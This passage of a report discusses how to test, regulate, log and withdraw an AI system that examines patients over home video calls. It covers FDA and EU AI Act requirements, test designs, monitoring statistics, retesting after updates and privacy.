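Many failures probably depend on one condition or on two together, such as dim light with a weak connection. A pairwise design includes every pair of conditions at least once, and 12 combinations are enough for this example. Each cell below gives the connection, and the picture is unmirrored unless noted.

| Lighting | New phone | Old phone | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
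| Bright | Good, mirrored | Fair | Poor |
| Moderate | Fair | Poor, mirrored | Good |
| Dim | Poor | Good | Fair, mirrored |
| Very dim | Good, mirrored | Fair | Poor |

With 300 trials in each cell, the total falls from 21,600 to 3,600. This reduction is justified only if no serious failure requires three conditions at once. That is doubtful here, because dim light, a cheap sensor and a weak connection worsen one another's effects. The table leaves out the combination of very dim light, an old phone and a poor connection, which could well be the worst.

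Testing only the worst supported conditions is another unsafe shortcut, because performance doesn't always improve with the picture. In one set of phone videos, the pulse-reading methods did worst in the brightest light. A moderately bad picture can also be more dangerous than a terrible one, because the quality check will reject the terrible one. The developer should therefore also test pictures that barely pass the quality check.

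Testing mirroring separately from the other conditions would halve the number of combinations, since flipping an image does not change its brightness or detail. This assumes that the mirror check works equally well in all conditions, but it may fail if a patient holds up a medicine box in a room too dim to read it.

A risk-based design spends most of its trials where a failure would do the most harm or is most likely. Showing that a failure rate is below 5% takes only 59 trials without a failure. A developer could run 59 trials in each of the 12 cells and 300 in each of three especially risky combinations, which comes to

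12 × 59 + 3 × 300 = 1,608 trials

This is realistic, but it depends on choosing the right three. Replay results and fault rates from silent running are a much better basis for that choice than guesswork. The 5% limit would be far too lax for a missed emergency, so it suits only less serious errors.

Finally, the developer could take a random sample of 300 calls from ordinary homes. A sample without failures would suggest that the average failure rate is below about 1%, but it could miss rare conditions. If one combination of conditions occurs on 1% of calls and always causes a failure, there is still a 5% chance that the sample includes none of those calls.

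### What US regulators ask for

The most relevant US document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which dates from January 2025 and is still a draft labeled "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finishing this document and drafting advice on generative AI.

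In the draft, FDA asks developers to describe a device's intended setting, such as the home, and to list compatible input devices and the procedures for capturing data. The labelling should explain how patients should prepare the input and how lost input could affect performance. A frozen video would be one example of lost input. FDA also asks for results broken down by patient characteristics, location and data collection equipment, with confidence intervals for every estimate. A developer who tested only new phones would have no results for older ones.

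The recommendations on device description and labelling contain no minimum light level, frame rate or bitrate, and no maximum packet loss, so the developer has to propose limits and the reviewer has to question them. A single limit for each would be hard to justify because different signs need different conditions. But unless the reviewer asks, a developer could follow the draft's headings closely and still present no evidence from tests in a dim room.

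The rules on planned changes are further along. According to FDA's page for the guidance, the agency finished *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a developer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The developer must specify in advance the changes and the tests each must pass. A plan might cover a higher frame rate for tremor examinations, if the new version passes the same paired tests. Adding jaundice to the list of supported signs would probably require a new application.

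FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes further but is not binding, and FDA stresses that it sets no expectations for future applications. The paper invites comments until 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

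The paper relates risk to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter report that FDA is considering whether patients face greater risks than professionals because patients are less able to judge an answer. FDA also asks about conversations that become more directive as they go on. Both concerns apply to a system that starts by asking about a sore shoulder and ends by telling the patient whether to see a doctor.

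According to Covington, FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this, because no developer can test every phone and every bedroom in advance. Medical Device Network (2025) also reports FDA's view that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real conditions. But Lenz writes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. Monitoring will quickly reveal that a new phone produces more rejected views, but it may never reveal a missed sign in a sharp but mirrored picture, so developers should test for such hidden errors before release.

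### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body. A system that diagnoses patients over video would very likely be high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the environment where they operate. This covers problems such as a dim kitchen or a failing connection, but the article sets no threshold for lighting or network quality.

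These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Those standards could include more specific tests. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

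Medical devices may also get a partial exemption from the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional deal from May that would let the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where the medical device rules already impose similar ones. How much Article 15 adds for a video consultation system may therefore depend on how the Commission uses that power.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is more relevant to home calls. Annex I requires developers of software for mobile devices to take account of external conditions, such as varying levels of light and noise, and to state the minimum hardware and network characteristics the software needs. The regulation sets no values for these, so developers have to choose them and support them with evidence. Developers who already have paired results for several light levels and bitrates can use them to set the limits.

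### What to log after release

The FDA uses the term "data drift" for changes in the input that may affect performance without users noticing. A phone update that smooths skin more heavily would be an example. Winter could also cause drift, because more patients call after dark.

To trace an error to its cause, the developer needs a record of each call that includes:

- the versions of the model, its instructions and the app
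- the phone model, the camera in use and the number of flips
- exposure, resolution, bitrate, packet loss and delay over time
- the times of the frames that reached the model
- every quality check, request for a better view and refusal to judge
- each finding with its evidence, and any correction by a clinician
- the later diagnosis, if the patient agrees to share it.

Excluding the conversation itself, this record is small. At 200 bytes a second, it takes up about 108 kilobytes for a nine-minute call, compared with about 100 megabytes for the video at 1.5 Mbps. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

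Logs are useful for detecting changes in the picture. Suppose the quality check usually rejects 20% of views, and one phone model supplies 200 views a week. About 40 rejections would be normal, and chance alone would seldom produce more than 51 or fewer than 29. Sixty rejections after a phone update would justify an investigation. Ten rejections would also justify one, because the quality check may have stopped working.

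Missed signs are much harder to find, because the patient doesn't notice them and the software doesn't record them. If clinicians review a random 2% of 10,000 consultations, they watch 200 calls, which takes 30 hours. If the AI misses a red flag on 1% of calls, they would expect to find two misses. If that rate doubled, they would expect four, but they would also find four or more 14% of the time at the original rate. The developer should add calls to the review that are more likely to contain errors, such as those with low bitrates, repeated requests or a later diagnosis that differs from the AI's.

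### When to withdraw the system

The developer should decide in advance which events will stop the system, because once it has paying customers it will have reasons to wait for more evidence. Statistical limits alone are too slow. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, a system at that limit would average three failures in 300 reviewed calls, and the developer would need to see seven before chance became an unlikely explanation. One confirmed case of severe harm should be enough to pause the system.

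| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The system misses a red flag that was visible or audible on the call. | Pause the affected examination for everyone and review similar calls. |
| A wrong side reaches a referral or medical record. | Stop naming sides on that app version and repeat the mirroring tests. |
| The system reports a visual finding from a period when no video arrived. | Stop automatic examination findings until software blocks the error. |
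| One group's results fall below the agreed limit. | Offer that group another form of examination while investigating. |
| The logs don't identify the model version. | Return to the last known version or stop the service. |

A pause can also harm patients who have no other way to get care, so the developer needs clinicians who can take over the calls. The developer must also tell earlier patients if the same fault may have affected their results.

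### Retesting after an update

Many developers will build on another company's model, and that company may change it. Hall Render notes that such models can influence when a system refuses a request and how its versions are controlled. An update could make the model more likely to answer and so less likely to report that a picture is too dark. Covington reports that FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to model updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

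A sensible contract would let the developer stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed testing. The developer can then run both versions on the same recordings as another paired test. Suppose an update raises accuracy on clear video from 90% to 93% but lowers correct abstention on unusable video from 80% to 60%. A developer who checked only the clear video would install the update without noticing the drop in abstention.

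How much to retest depends on what changed. An app update requires the mirroring card test on every supported phone and a full replay. A new model also requires live sessions, because it may word its requests differently. Nagda and colleagues' simulated conversations can catch new faults in questioning with few resources, but they can't catch faults in vision. Phone makers release updates on their own schedule, so the developer also has to check the logs for software versions it has never tested.

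After a developer has corrected the system several times using recordings of the same 300 patients, good results may show only that the system has learned those cases. Some recordings should stay hidden from the development team, and new ones should replace part of the test set each year.

### The privacy cost of home video

Keeping video makes errors easier to investigate, but a home recording may also show a patient undressed, a child in the background or letters with an address. Other people in the room may never have agreed to appear. Blurring faces protects identity but removes the evidence of pallor, pain or a drooping eyelid.

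Shah and colleagues kept their recordings in a restricted folder, and the doctors who played the patients had signed an agreement that allowed the use of identifiable video. Real patients have more to lose from a leak and may feel unable to refuse storage if they need the consultation. They should therefore be asked about storage separately, and their answer shouldn't affect their care.

A developer doesn't have to keep everything. It could keep the small technical log for every call and the short clips that support each finding for a few weeks. It would also need some full recordings to catch signs the system did not report. It could collect these from a random sample of patients who agree, and delete them after review.

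A permanent set of several hundred recordings from well-informed volunteers would be enough for retesting, and the developer could delete most other video quickly. But volunteers may differ from other patients. People in crowded or untidy homes may be less willing to share video, and their calls may have the worst pictures. The developer can use the technical logs to compare the volunteers' light, phones and connections with everyone else's, then recruit more people whose conditions are missing from the set.

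Checking results by skin tone also requires sensitive data. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to all AI systems, but only where the use is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer could ask test volunteers for their skin type instead of estimating it from every patient's face, but a problem that appears in one group only after release would then be harder to notice.
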